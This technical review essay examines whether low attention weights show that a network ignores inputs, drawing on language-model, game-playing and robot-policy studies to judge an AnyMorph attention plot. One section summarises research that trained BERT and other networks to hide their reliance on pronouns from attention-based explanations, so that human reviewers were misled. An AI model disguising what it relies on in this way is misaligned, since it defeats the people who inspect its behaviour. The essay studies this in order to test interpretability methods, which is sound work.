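Serrano and Smith deleted the highest weights first and rescaled the rest, so their result is weaker evidence than it seems against inferring that a model ignores inputs with low weights. Suppose one word has 90% of the weight and a hundred others share the remaining 10%. Deleting the first word multiplies each of the other weights by ten. If the decision survives, the hundred words can support it at these higher weights, but they may have contributed almost nothing at their original ones. Deleting the lowest weights first would have tested whether they contributed. Joshi and Hauskrecht did this for three variables in their forecasting model.

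Their comparison of encoders is more useful here. Decisions survived longest in networks with recurrent encoders, which can spread information across the whole text. They changed sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, and soonest with no encoder. In the networks with no encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace's correlations follow the same pattern, with the weights better reflecting what a network uses when it mixes its inputs less before the attention layer.

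This weakens the plot from *AnyMorph* as evidence, because the model has three encoder layers. Serrano and Smith caution that they did not test the multi-head attention used in such networks, which may behave differently.

### Networks that depend on words they barely attend to

The clearest counterexamples to the idea that a network ignores inputs with low attention weights come from *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019). Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for attending to words that the networks needed for high accuracy. In one task, the network had to label a biography as being about a man or a woman, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. The penalty reduced the attention on the pronouns almost to zero, but accuracy hardly changed. The networks tested included BERT, a language model with 12 attention layers.

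| Network | Accuracy with pronouns hidden | Attention on pronouns, no penalty | Attention on pronouns, with penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors with no mixing | 66.8% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| BiLSTM | 63.3% | 96.8% | Below 0.000001% | 100% |
| BERT | 72.8% | 80.8% | Below 0.001% | 99.9% |

The networks could not have reached such accuracy without using the pronouns, but anyone who looked only at the attention weights after this training would have concluded that the networks ignored them.

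Pruthi and colleagues then set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero, to find out how the information was getting through. The BiLSTM still labelled more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because it had passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. The network with no mixing fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. It had been getting the answer through the last 0.8% of its attention, and had enlarged the pronouns' vectors to make up for the low weight. (Later methods correct attention weights for the size of the vectors, one of several repairs listed in *Order in the Court* (2021).)

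Both routes are possible in the humanoid's policy. Even without any mixing, a weight of 0.8% can be enough, and it is slightly more than the 0.6% each of the humanoid's sensors would get if attention were spread evenly. A cell with that weight looks dark in a plot but could still provide everything a network needs from an input.

Such weights misled three graduate students in a small study. The students looked at predictions of whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician, with the attended words highlighted. All the networks used gender to reach their accuracy of about 96%. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the attention was ordinary, but none when it was manipulated. They still rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated highlights at an average of 2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. In the terms used by *Improving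 the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), the manipulated highlights were plausible, meaning that people found them convincing, but not faithful.

These experiments are limited evidence about a walking policy, because Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained their networks to hide what they used and Trabucco and colleagues did not. Hiding it could also reduce accuracy. In a task where each film review came with an irrelevant sentence attached, the two smaller networks lost much of their accuracy when the penalty pushed their attention away from the review, and only BERT stayed accurate.

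The experiments prove that a network can depend completely on an input whose attention weight is near zero. They don't show how often this happens in networks trained normally. Normal training doesn't prevent it, because a walking policy learns from its return, which is the same whether information about a joint reaches the motors through that joint's own token or through another one. Weights as extreme as those in the table are probably rare without a penalty, but the mixing of information between tokens that makes them possible is routine.

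### Untested claims about game-playing agents

The language results concern single predictions, not policies running in a closed loop. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines how researchers explain Atari-playing policies with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter to the policy. Some of these maps show attention weights, but most show how much the policy's output responds to small changes in the image.

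Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about such policies in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. The papers backed only three of the claims with any further experiment. Nine claims rested on attention maps, and none of those nine had an experiment behind it. (The fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest is not one of the listed claims.)

Several of the 46 claims have the same form as the one about *AnyMorph*. According to one paper, a policy that crosses a road in Freeway "correctly ignores" the cars that are far away. Another notes that a policy playing Pong attends to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". A third, which used attention, describes a policy that "completely ignores" targets at the top of the screen. In each case the researchers inferred this from a map, without removing or changing the objects supposedly ignored.

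Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations of their own, based on patterns in saliency maps. They used versions of the games in which they could edit the state of play directly, for instance by moving an enemy, and the game then drew the new screen.

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** The gap that the ball has cut through the wall of bricks lights up on the map, which suggests that the policy has learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the gap became more or less salient depending on where it was. The policy was not responding to gaps as such.
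- **The score in Amidar.** The displayed score was salient throughout the game. Atrey and colleagues altered it in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The saliency stayed much the same, but the policy's reward fell by different amounts.
- **Enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed to be more salient than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful link between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it either.

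The score experiment is the most relevant to broken sensors. A displayed score is an input like any other, and corrupting it lowered the reward by an amount that the saliency map did not predict. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.29 for any of the three kinds of map tested.

None of the three kinds of map that Atrey and colleagues tested was an attention map, and all three explanations began from something salient, so the experiments don't directly test the inference that a policy ignores inputs with low attention weights. They still make that inference look risky. The maps come from measuring how the output responds to changes in the input, which should be better evidence of use than an attention weight, but people still misread them.

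### Stable attention maps in a speech detector

More recent work has tested attention maps in networks whose layout is closer to that of *AnyMorph*. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, studied a fake-voice detector that has to catch both synthetic speech and replayed recordings of a real person. Six groups of hand-designed acoustic measurements act as queries that attend to 13 layers of WavLM, a large speech model. The result is a matrix with 6 rows and 13 columns, much like the humanoid's matrix of motors and sensors.

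Won tested separately whether this matrix was stable and whether it was faithful. For stability, he recalculated the average matrix on 200 random resamplings of the recordings. The results were almost identical, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. For faithfulness, he removed one WavLM layer at a time from the attention stage and measured how much the error rate rose. If the matrix is faithful, removing the layers with the most attention should raise the error rate the most.

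For replayed recordings, attention and damage had a rank correlation of +0.62, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers (p = 0.35). The same trained network's attention weights were therefore reasonably faithful for replay attacks but had no demonstrated connection to its decisions for synthetic speech attacks.

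A further experiment suggests why. The detector's final stage receives both the output of the attention stage and a plain average of the WavLM layers, which bypasses attention. When Won set the attention output to zero, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. Since the detector handled synthetic speech better without the attention output, it is unsurprising that the weights failed to predict which layers mattered there.

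Won points out that neighbouring layers of a speech model contain overlapping information, so removing one in the faithfulness test may barely affect the detector's performance even if the detector was using it. The result for synthetic speech could therefore be due to an insensitive test rather than an unfaithful map. The humanoid's sensor readings also overlap, so any test that removes its sensors one at a time would have the same problem.

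The correlations cover the whole range of weights, so they apply to low weights as well as high ones, though 13 points are too few to examine the low end separately. The more useful lesson is that a stable attention pattern may not show what a model uses. Won's map for synthetic speech was stable, but it did not show which layers the detector used. The *AnyMorph* plot comes from one body in one trial. If the same cells stayed dark in more episodes, that would show that the pattern is typical, but it would not show that the policy ignores those sensors.

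### Pruned images and altered hidden states in robot policies

Two papers from 2026 tested attention in large models that control robot arms. *Beyond Attention Magnitude* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied discarding image tokens to save time. Liu and colleagues ranked the 256 image tokens that the model, CogACT, normally receives by the total attention each received. They then compared keeping only the top 45 with skipping the highest-ranked tokens and keeping 45 from further down.

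When the task was to open or close a drawer, the robot's success rate with the lower-ranked tokens was 77.3%, well above the rate with the top 45 and 4.6 percentage points above the rate with all 256. When the task was to move one object near another, the success rate was higher with the top 45 (80.0%) than with the lower-ranked tokens (73.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that removing the most-attended tokens helped in the drawer task because those tokens were misleading.

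This result, from a policy acting in a closed loop, is good evidence against the inference from high weights but much weaker evidence against the inference from low weights. The lower-ranked set came from the bottom of a larger group of highly ranked tokens, not from the tokens with the least attention overall. Both sets left those out, and the robot still did better on the drawer task than with the full image. If anything, this fits the idea that tokens with very little attention are dispensable, at least in that task.

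Liu and colleagues also looked for a way to tell when high attention could be trusted. The best sign they found was how much the ranking of tokens changed from one layer to the next. High attention was less reliable when the ranking stayed the same. This measure distinguished unreliable cases from reliable ones with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suspect that when the ranking doesn't change, the model relies on an irrelevant feature early on and never corrects the error. Like Won's results, this means that consistency is a poor substitute for testing what the model uses.

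Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, compared attention with a direct measure of dependence. They used the image's average colour to cover the object the robot was supposed to handle, and measured how much this changed the model's hidden state, the internal vector from which it computes the action. A larger change means the action depends more on seeing the object. As controls, they covered a similar area of background or the same number of scattered pixels, and these changed the hidden state roughly half as much.

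Zhao and colleagues found that this dependence fades in the last layers of such models. Their method, STAR, counteracts the fading without retraining by blending earlier layers' updates into those of later layers. In the robot model π0.5, covering the object changed the late hidden state by 5.6% without STAR and 8.7% with it. The model's average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 48.2% to 50.1%.

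The attention maps looked similar with and without STAR in the three late layers that Zhao and colleagues show, and the share of attention on the object was also close. A researcher comparing only the maps would have missed that the hidden state's dependence on the object rose by more than half.

STAR changes the updates to the hidden state but not the attention calculation, so its effect was likely to be clearer in those updates. The result shows that nearly the same attention weights can accompany quite different degrees of dependence on an input, because the input's effect also depends on what the network does with the information after attention has collected it. Two policies could therefore have equally dark cells for a sensor and differ in how much its reading affects the torques. However, the result doesn't establish that attention weights usually fail to reflect dependence, and the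 object was not an input with near-zero weight.

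## The view that only an enforced mask shows an input is ignored

People who take a middle position accept much of the sceptics' case against ordinary attention weights but make an exception for enforced masks. If an engineer builds a network so that a zero completely cuts off an input, they argue, a zero shows that the network ignores that input. This evidence comes from the network's design, so nobody has to judge how small a weight must be before the input counts as ignored.

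Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, argue for this view using a simple case. SPARTAN is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, and it has one token for each object. Suppose only one object affects the outcome. A softmax network can predict the outcome while giving larger weights to irrelevant objects, as long as the relevant object's weight is above zero. Any threshold between "used" and "ignored" may then exclude the relevant object or include several irrelevant ones.

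Lei and colleagues compared networks' attention with the true graph of which objects affect which in two simulated environments. The graphs from an ordinary transformer, which uses softmax attention, were wrong by more than six edges on average, even when they chose the attention threshold that worked best. The graphs from SPARTAN, which blocks attention with masks of zeros and ones, were wrong by fewer than two. The transformer's predictions were only slightly less accurate than SPARTAN's.

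This comparison doesn't prove that the transformer's weights misrepresented what it used, because the true graph describes the environment and not the network. The transformer may have used irrelevant objects. Another test suggests it did, since removing irrelevant objects from a version of the game Pong changed its prediction error by 1,140%. The evidence better supports the conclusion that enforced sparsity helps a network learn which inputs matter.

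### From a removed sensor to a small weight

The strongest guarantee comes from removing an input before the network receives it. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) describes policies for robot arms that use camera images and no proprioception, so a faulty joint reading can't enter the network. Information about the joints still can, because a camera may see the arm. The policies also depend heavily on their cameras: when a two-armed robot used only one arm, unfamiliar images in the idle arm's visual input could occasionally make that arm move unexpectedly. (AttentionAgent, a policy that keeps only the image patches it ranks highest, chooses what to remove afresh at each step.)

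A binary mask is weaker, because it blocks attention to a token but leaves the token in the network. *Body Transformer* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed mask that lets each part of a robot's body attend only to itself and its direct neighbours. The mask sets every other attention score to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those parts a weight of exactly zero. But information moves one link further along the body with each layer, so a foot sensor is cut off from the hip only if there are more links between them than the network has layers.

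It also matters whether the mask comes before or after the softmax. SPARTAN applies it afterwards, so a masked token no longer contributes its value, but its score still reduces the other tokens' weights. In the earlier example of four sensors, the knee angle has a score of 3. If it is masked after the softmax, the other three sensors produce an output of −0.024. If the knee's score then rises to 5, their weights shrink and the output becomes −0.004, although the knee is still masked. With the mask applied before the softmax, the output is −0.151 in both cases.

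A small soft weight gives the weakest guarantee that a policy ignores an input. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that penalising softmax weights makes them small but still lets information through. The *AnyMorph* policy has only soft weights. The caption of its attention plot says the policy ignores sensors by "zeroing their attention weights", but a softmax cannot make a weight exactly zero.

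### Counting the routes from an input to the output

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) applied SPARTAN's masks to reinforcement learning in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*. Their policy plays video games from the screen image. A convolutional network, which processes an image in small overlapping patches, turns the screen into tokens, each with a position label. The tokens attend to one another over several layers, and a final attention step combines them into one vector from which the policy chooses its action.

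For every pair of tokens in every layer, the network draws a mask entry of 1 or 0 at random:

M_ij = 1 with probability σ(q′_i · k′_j + β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The vectors q′ and k′ are a second set of queries and keys used only for the mask, and β sets how many mask entries are open when training starts. If M_ij is 0, token i can't attend to token j in that layer. The mask comes before the softmax, so the masked token gets no attention weight.

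To find out whether an input can still reach the output indirectly, Horsch and colleagues use SPARTAN's path matrix, which counts the open routes across all layers. For two layers it is

A = (M² + I)(M¹ + I)

where M¹ and M² are the masks of the first and second layers. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It accounts for the residual connections, which bypass the mask.

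Suppose a policy has three tokens, for a foot, a knee and a hip, and computes its action from the hip token alone. Each layer's mask has only one open entry, which lets the knee attend to the foot in the first layer and the hip attend to the knee in the second. Each row below is for a receiving token, and the three numbers in a cell show what it receives from the foot, the knee and the hip, in that order.

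| Receiving token | Layer 1: M¹ + I | Layer 2: M² + I | Path matrix A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| Knee | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Hip | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

The mask blocks the hip from attending to the foot in both layers, so a plot of either layer would show a dark cell for that pair. But the path matrix has a 1 there: (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1. The foot's reading passes to the knee in the first layer and from the knee to the hip in the second. If the first layer also blocked the knee from attending to the foot, the entry would be 0, and the foot could not affect the action.

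During training, an extra loss pushes the network towards a chosen share of open routes:

loss = (α − open routes / maximum routes)²

α defaults to 0.05. The network would use every route at α = 1 and would receive nothing from the screen at α = 0.

A policy allowed 5% of the routes can still use all of its inputs. With n tokens and L layers, there are at most n(n + 1)^L routes to the output, or 48 in the example. The policy in that example uses three of them, or 6.25%, and still receives information from all three tokens. With 64 tokens and two layers, 5% would be 13,520 routes, and 64 are enough to give every token one. The loss therefore makes the network sparser without guaranteeing that it ignores any input. To find what the policy ignores at a given step, one has to look for tokens with no open route to the output.

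The random draws weaken the guarantee further, because a sigmoid, like a softmax, never returns exactly zero. If the policy still draws its masks at random after training, an entry with a 1% chance of opening will open about ten times in an episode of 1,000 steps.

### Results on new game levels

Horsch and colleagues tested the policy on ten games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each policy trained on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then played 100 levels that it had not seen. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds and compared four designs:

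- a convolutional network without attention
- the attention policy without masks
- the attention policy with a mask over the input image
- the attention policy with sparse masks in every layer

The input mask follows *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023), which trains a small network to dim distracting pixels by multiplying each pixel by a number between 0 and 1.

The sparse policy had the highest average return on new levels in nine of the ten games. In the tenth, coinrun, it was about level with the convolutional network. Dodgeball, where the player dodges balls and enemies, and maze show how much the benefit varied:

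| Average return | Dodgeball, training levels | Dodgeball, new levels | Maze, training levels | Maze, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 6.90 | 2.19 | 9.26 | 4.69 |
| Attention | 5.33 | 3.85 | 5.78 | 4.88 |
| Attention with input mask | 6.81 | 4.86 | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Sparse masked attention | 13.24 | 10.95 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

In dodgeball, the sparse policy's return on new levels was nearly three times that of the attention policy without masks. Horsch and colleagues attribute this to removing unnecessary information, since a good move in dodgeball depends mostly on what is near the player. But most of the advantage was already present on the training levels. The two policies differed much less in how much of their training return they kept on new levels, with the sparse policy keeping 83% and the policy without masks 72%. The masks may have helped the policy learn the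 game as much as they helped it cope with new levels.

In the maze task, the gain on new levels was only about half a point, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.29 on the two averages. Horsch and colleagues had expected little benefit, because finding a way through a maze takes information about almost all of it. The route count helps explain why the sparse policy still did so well on the training mazes, since 5% of the routes can be enough to connect every part of the screen to the output.

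These experiments measure returns and don't test what happens when a masked input changes. They are good evidence that sparse masks are useful, but they don't show how many inputs the policies ignored.

### Masks computed from the inputs they hide

Horsch and colleagues argue that their masks should be more reliable than a mask over the input image. A network that computes an image mask from the whole observation has "no known invariances", so a change to any part of the observation might change the mask. A new background might therefore make the network hide the wrong pixels. In the first layer of their own model, each mask entry depends on only two tokens, so a change anywhere else can't affect it. In later layers, the tokens also carry information from other tokens, but only what the earlier masks let through.

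The argument is somewhat unfair to MaDi, whose mask comes from a three-layer convolutional network. Such a network ordinarily computes each pixel's mask value from a small area around that pixel, so changes far away wouldn't affect that value either.

The larger problem for a claim about ignored sensors is that each mask entry is computed from two tokens, one of which is the token it may hide. Changes in other inputs don't affect the entry, but a broken sensor changes its own token and so can change the entry. Suppose that a working sensor gives its mask entry a score of −6, so that the entry opens with a probability of 0.2%. If the sensor sticks at an unusual value and the score rises to 2, the probability becomes 88%, and the mask would probably let the faulty reading through. The design doesn't prevent this, and only changing the sensor's reading would show whether it happens.

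The choice of which inputs to mask can also reveal information about their values. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selection avoids such leaks only if its probability doesn't depend on the values of the inputs it leaves out. They describe an earlier case in which a network recognised handwritten digits as accurately as possible from a single pixel per image. One part of the network had already recognised the digit, and its choice of pixel encoded the answer for the other part.

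*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profits depend on different drinks in warm and cold weather. A network can hide the temperature on every warm day, and its later stages can then take a hidden temperature to mean warm weather. Similarly, a walking policy might mask its foot-contact sensor whenever the foot is in the air. The path matrix would show no route from the sensor at those steps, even though the policy was using the fact that the foot was off the ground.

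In *TacVLA* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues build a similar mask into a robot policy. It sets the readings of a touch sensor on the robot's gripper to zero unless enough points on the sensor exceed a pressure threshold. The sensor's own readings therefore control the mask, and a closed mask indicates that there is no contact. The mask guarantees that weak noise has no effect, because every pattern of pressure below the threshold gives the network the same input. However, a sensor stuck at high pressure would open the mask.

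A fixed mask avoids both problems. In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) train robot policies with a mask that stays the same whatever the robot observes. They argue that a mask computed from the observation would give irrelevant information another way into the policy. Their mask uses a softmax, though, so its weights are small rather than zero. A mask that was both fixed and binary would give a stronger guarantee, but it couldn't adapt to the situation, for example by hiding the foot sensor in mid-air and using it on landing. Oosterhuis and colleagues offer a compromise in which the network chooses its inputs in rounds, basing each choice only on inputs it has already selected. A walking policy could, for example, always read the torso's tilt and use that alone to decide whether to read the feet.

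### What the sceptic and the AnyMorph reader could accept

A sceptic about attention weights would not accept exact zeros alone as proof that an input is ignored. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested text classifiers that used sparsemax. They measured how widely each vector inside the network drew on the words of the text, on a scale from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.91. A zero weight on one vector therefore didn't mean that the network ignored the corresponding word, because other vectors also carried information about that word.

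The path matrix answers this objection if it covers every layer that mixes tokens. In the policy of Horsch and colleagues, it can't do so for individual pixels, because the convolutional network mixes neighbouring pixels into the tokens before the matrix begins. A sceptic could still accept that, at a given step and with the masks held fixed, a token with no open route has no effect on the action. But the masks might change if the sensor reading changed, and a sceptic would want an experiment to test that.

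This view is harder to reconcile with the *AnyMorph* interpretation. Every softmax weight in that policy is above zero, so by the standard of the path matrix the policy ignores none of its 162 sensors. A reader who accepts the interpretation could cite Draye and colleagues, who added binary masks to trained language models and continued the training. One model ended up using only 0.22% of its attention connections and another 0.44%, and both predicted text almost as well as before. Most soft attention therefore seems to be dispensable. But the models could adapt to the masks during the further training, so the result doesn't show what the original network used. Retraining a policy without a sensor has the same limit.

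The same method could be tried on the *AnyMorph* policy, with masks in both the encoder and the decoder. If the humanoid still walked and some sensors had no route to any motor, that would be much better evidence than the published plot, although it would apply only to the retrained policy. The reader's remaining argument about the original policy is that a weight can be too close to zero to matter, which depends on how large an effect such a weight can have.

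## How much a sensor with a small attention weight can still affect the action

Within a single attention head, a small weight firmly limits what a sensor can contribute. This limit follows from the definition of attention, and it is the best argument for the *AnyMorph* interpretation. But it applies only to one token in one head, and a sensor's reading can affect the torque in other ways.

### What a low episode maximum guarantees

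Take one motor, one layer and one head. The head's output is o = sum_j a_j v_j, so sensor j contributes the vector a_j v_j. Let A_j be the sensor's episode maximum and V_j the greatest length that its value vector reaches during the episode. Then at every step

length of a_j v_j ≤ A_j × V_j

If a sensor's attention weight never exceeds 0.004 and its value vector is never longer than 2, the sensor adds a vector of length at most 0.008 to the attention output. This holds however the network was trained.

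A small weight also limits the effect of small changes in the reading. A reading x_j can change the value vector, or it can change the key and so shift the weights of all the sensors. Assume for now that the reading affects only its own token and that the query stays fixed. The effect through the value is the weight times the change in the value. For the key, suppose the score s_j rises by a small amount ds. The softmax then raises a_j by a_j(1 − a_j) ds and lowers every other weight a_i by a_i a_j ds. Multiplying these changes by the value vectors and adding them up gives a_j(v_j − o) ds. The two effects together are

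do/dx_j = a_j × [ dv_j/dx_j + (v_j − o) × ds_j/dx_j ]

Both parts contain the factor a_j. As the weight approaches zero, so does the sensor's influence, unless the terms in brackets are very large.

There is an equally exact formula for deleting a token. Language models store a key and a value for each earlier token, and engineers discard some of them to save memory, so they need to know what each one contributes. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, prove that deleting token j changes the output by

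a_j / (1 − a_j) × (o − v_j)

The example of four sensors from the first section, where the output is about 0.40, shows how these effects compare:

| Sensor | Value v_j | Change per unit of value (= a_j) | Change per unit of score | Change if the token is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee angle | 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.088 | −0.546 |
| Hip velocity | −1.0 | 0.114 | −0.158 | 0.179 |
| Torso height | 2.0 | 0.042 | 0.067 | −0.070 |
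| Foot contact | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.003 | −0.003 |

Foot contact has the smallest effect in every column. However, hip velocity has a larger effect through its score than knee angle does, even though its weight is less than a seventh as large. The knee's value is already close to the output, so giving the knee more attention changes little.

For *AnyMorph*, the "small changes" must be very small. Trabucco and colleagues pass each reading through sine and cosine functions with frequencies from 1/10 to 1,000 before it enters the network. The fastest functions change sign when the reading changes by about 0.003, so the slopes in the brackets could be steep. A larger change in the reading still has a small effect through its own token if the attention weight stays small throughout the change, but a plot of one episode can't show whether the weight would stay small.

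The bound also applies to the head's output, not the torque. The network multiplies that output by another matrix, adds it to what the motor's token already holds, rescales the sum and passes it through another layer with 256 units. A final step reduces 128 numbers to one and squeezes it between −1 and 1. Every step before the squeezing can enlarge a difference, so whether a contribution of 0.008 is negligible depends on how strongly those steps respond to it.

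### Short weights and long value vectors

The bound depends on the length of the value vector as well as the weight, but the *AnyMorph* plot shows only the weight. A sensor with a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of length 30 contributes a vector of length 0.6. A sensor with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3, although its weight is 30 times as high.

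Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much the lengths of value vectors vary in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. They measured each vector after multiplying it by the output matrix, because that is the form in which it enters the sum. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the head where the lengths varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

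A spread of 22% can reorder tokens with similar weights, but it can't make a token with a weight of 0.004 contribute about as much as one with a weight of 0.3. Even a factor of 13 would not reverse the example above, where the lengths differ by a factor of 60. For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and length was only −0.06, so BERT didn't systematically offset low weights with long vectors. The network that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of pronouns did offset them this way, but its training included a penalty that encouraged it.

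Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, found a token in LLaMA2-7B-chat that had less attention than others in some heads of the last layer but a much longer value vector. When they kept only half of the stored tokens, choosing them by attention weight times value vector length gave better results than choosing by weight alone in 12 to 14 of 16 tasks, depending on the model and the method of comparison. Most of the gains were below two points out of 100, so the weights alone were already a reasonable guide.

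The argument for the *AnyMorph* interpretation therefore doesn't rule out long value vectors, though this is probably not its largest weakness. Anyone with the trained policy could easily check this by measuring the vectors.

### Many small weights together

A limit on each sensor is a weak limit on all of them together. Suppose that for one motor, 150 of the humanoid's 162 readings have an episode maximum of 0.004. All 150 cells would look black, but together they could hold up to 60% of the motor's attention at a given step. (They might hold less, because they need not all peak at the same time.)

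Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, give an exact formula for the effect of deleting all the low-weight tokens at once. If τ is their total weight, the output moves by

τ × distance between the average low-weight value and the average high-weight value

where each average takes the attention weights into account. In the example, τ is 0.6. If the two averages are a distance of 1 apart, deleting all 150 sensors moves the output by 0.6. If the averages are the same, deleting them changes nothing.

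The joint effect therefore depends on whether the small individual effects add up or cancel out. In *DropKV*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effects of deleting low-weight tokens all lean towards a common direction, using three language models processing texts of 128,000 tokens. The effects did so in about 91% of the tested combinations of layer, head and text position in two of the models, and in about 77% in the third. The lean was usually slight. In the median case, the least aligned token had 7% to 11% of its effect along the common direction.

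The effects of deleting individual sensors don't cancel completely if they point even slightly in the same direction. Suppose each dark sensor's value vector is a distance of 1 from the head's output, so that deleting one sensor moves the output by about 0.004. If at least a tenth of each effect pointed the same way, deleting all 150 sensors would move the output by at least 0.06, or 15 times as much. Rescaling the remaining weights would increase this further. These figures only show what is possible, because a walking policy's value vectors may be quite different from a language model's.

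*OpenAttention* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a group of low-weight tokens can matter. Yu and colleagues let the language model Llama-3.1-8B attend fully to only 1% of the tokens in each text. They grouped the rest into clusters and replaced each cluster with its average key and value. The model scored 86.3 on a set of difficult tasks, compared with 87.0 with full attention. The best earlier method they tested scored 48.2 with the same 1% limit. The earlier methods discard the remaining tokens or take a small sample of them, but they also choose the 1% differently, which may account for some of the gap.

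In those tasks, the model needed the average of the tokens it barely attended to, but almost none of their individual details. A walking policy could depend on sensors with small attention weights in the same way. It would then almost ignore each of these sensors individually while still depending on them as a group.

### Readings that reach the motor through other tokens

The derivation assumed that a reading affects only its own token, which is false for *AnyMorph* because its encoder mixes the sensor tokens. A small attention weight on the knee's token limits what comes from that token, but the hip's token may also contain information about the knee's reading.

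The second route can easily be larger. Suppose that a unit change in the knee's reading changes the knee's value vector by 1 and the hip's by 0.1. If the motor's attention weights are 0.004 on the knee and 0.3 on the hip, the effect is 0.004 through the knee's own token and 0.03 through the hip's.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this kind of mixing in BERT. For each position in a sentence, they calculated how sensitive the internal vector was to each original word, and what share of the total sensitivity belonged to the word at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. Through the first three layers, the word at that position was always the largest single contributor.

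If the *AnyMorph* encoder mixes its inputs as much as BERT does, the knee's token would still depend more on the knee than on any other single sensor, but the other sensors together would account for most of its sensitivity. The column labels in the attention plot would then be only partly right. BERT may mix its inputs more than a walking policy does, because it learned to predict missing words from the words around them.

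In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied encoder-decoder networks that transcribe and translate speech, a design closer to that of *AnyMorph*. They hid random parts of the recording to see which ones affected each output word, and compared the results with the cross-attention weights. They then did the same with parts of the encoder's output, which removes the effect of mixing from the comparison. By their estimate, cross-attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the input and at best 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are based on correlations, so they measure how closely the attention weights match the relevance scores, not shares of information. The closer match with the encoder's output suggests that mixing explains part of the mismatch, but some remained after its effect was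 removed.

### Earlier layers and combined heads

The derivation also kept the query fixed, but in the last decoder layer the query comes from a motor token that already contains sensor information from the first two layers. If the knee's reading entered the token there, it can change the query and so redistribute the attention over all 162 sensors. The size of this effect does not depend on the knee's weight in the last layer. The knee's cell could therefore be black throughout the episode while the knee's reading determines which other cells are bright.

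Applying the bound to a sensor's token therefore requires the token's maximum attention weight over the episode in all three decoder layers, and the plot shows only one of those layers.

Combining the heads is a smaller problem. The last layer has two heads, but the plot shows a single matrix. If each cell is the average of the two heads, the weight in either head is at most twice the plotted value, so a cell at 0.004 means at most 0.008 in either head. If the matrix shows only one head, the other head's weights are unknown. In the speech networks, Papi and colleagues found that cross-attention agreed better with their measurements when they averaged it over several heads and layers, which is another reason not to rely on a single layer.

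### Tokens that absorb spare attention

Softmax weights sum to one, so an attention head must put its attention somewhere even when no token has useful information for it. In many trained networks, it goes to a token that contributes very little, known as an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a leading explanation, the "no-op" theory, in which a large weight on a short value vector allows the head to do almost nothing. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), researchers have found sinks in transformers of all sizes, including models that process images. Some heads give so much of their attention to sinks that they do little else.

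The measurements fit the no-op theory. In BERT, the marker that separates two passages gets a lot of attention, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight it gets, the shorter its value vector tends to be (correlation −0.69).

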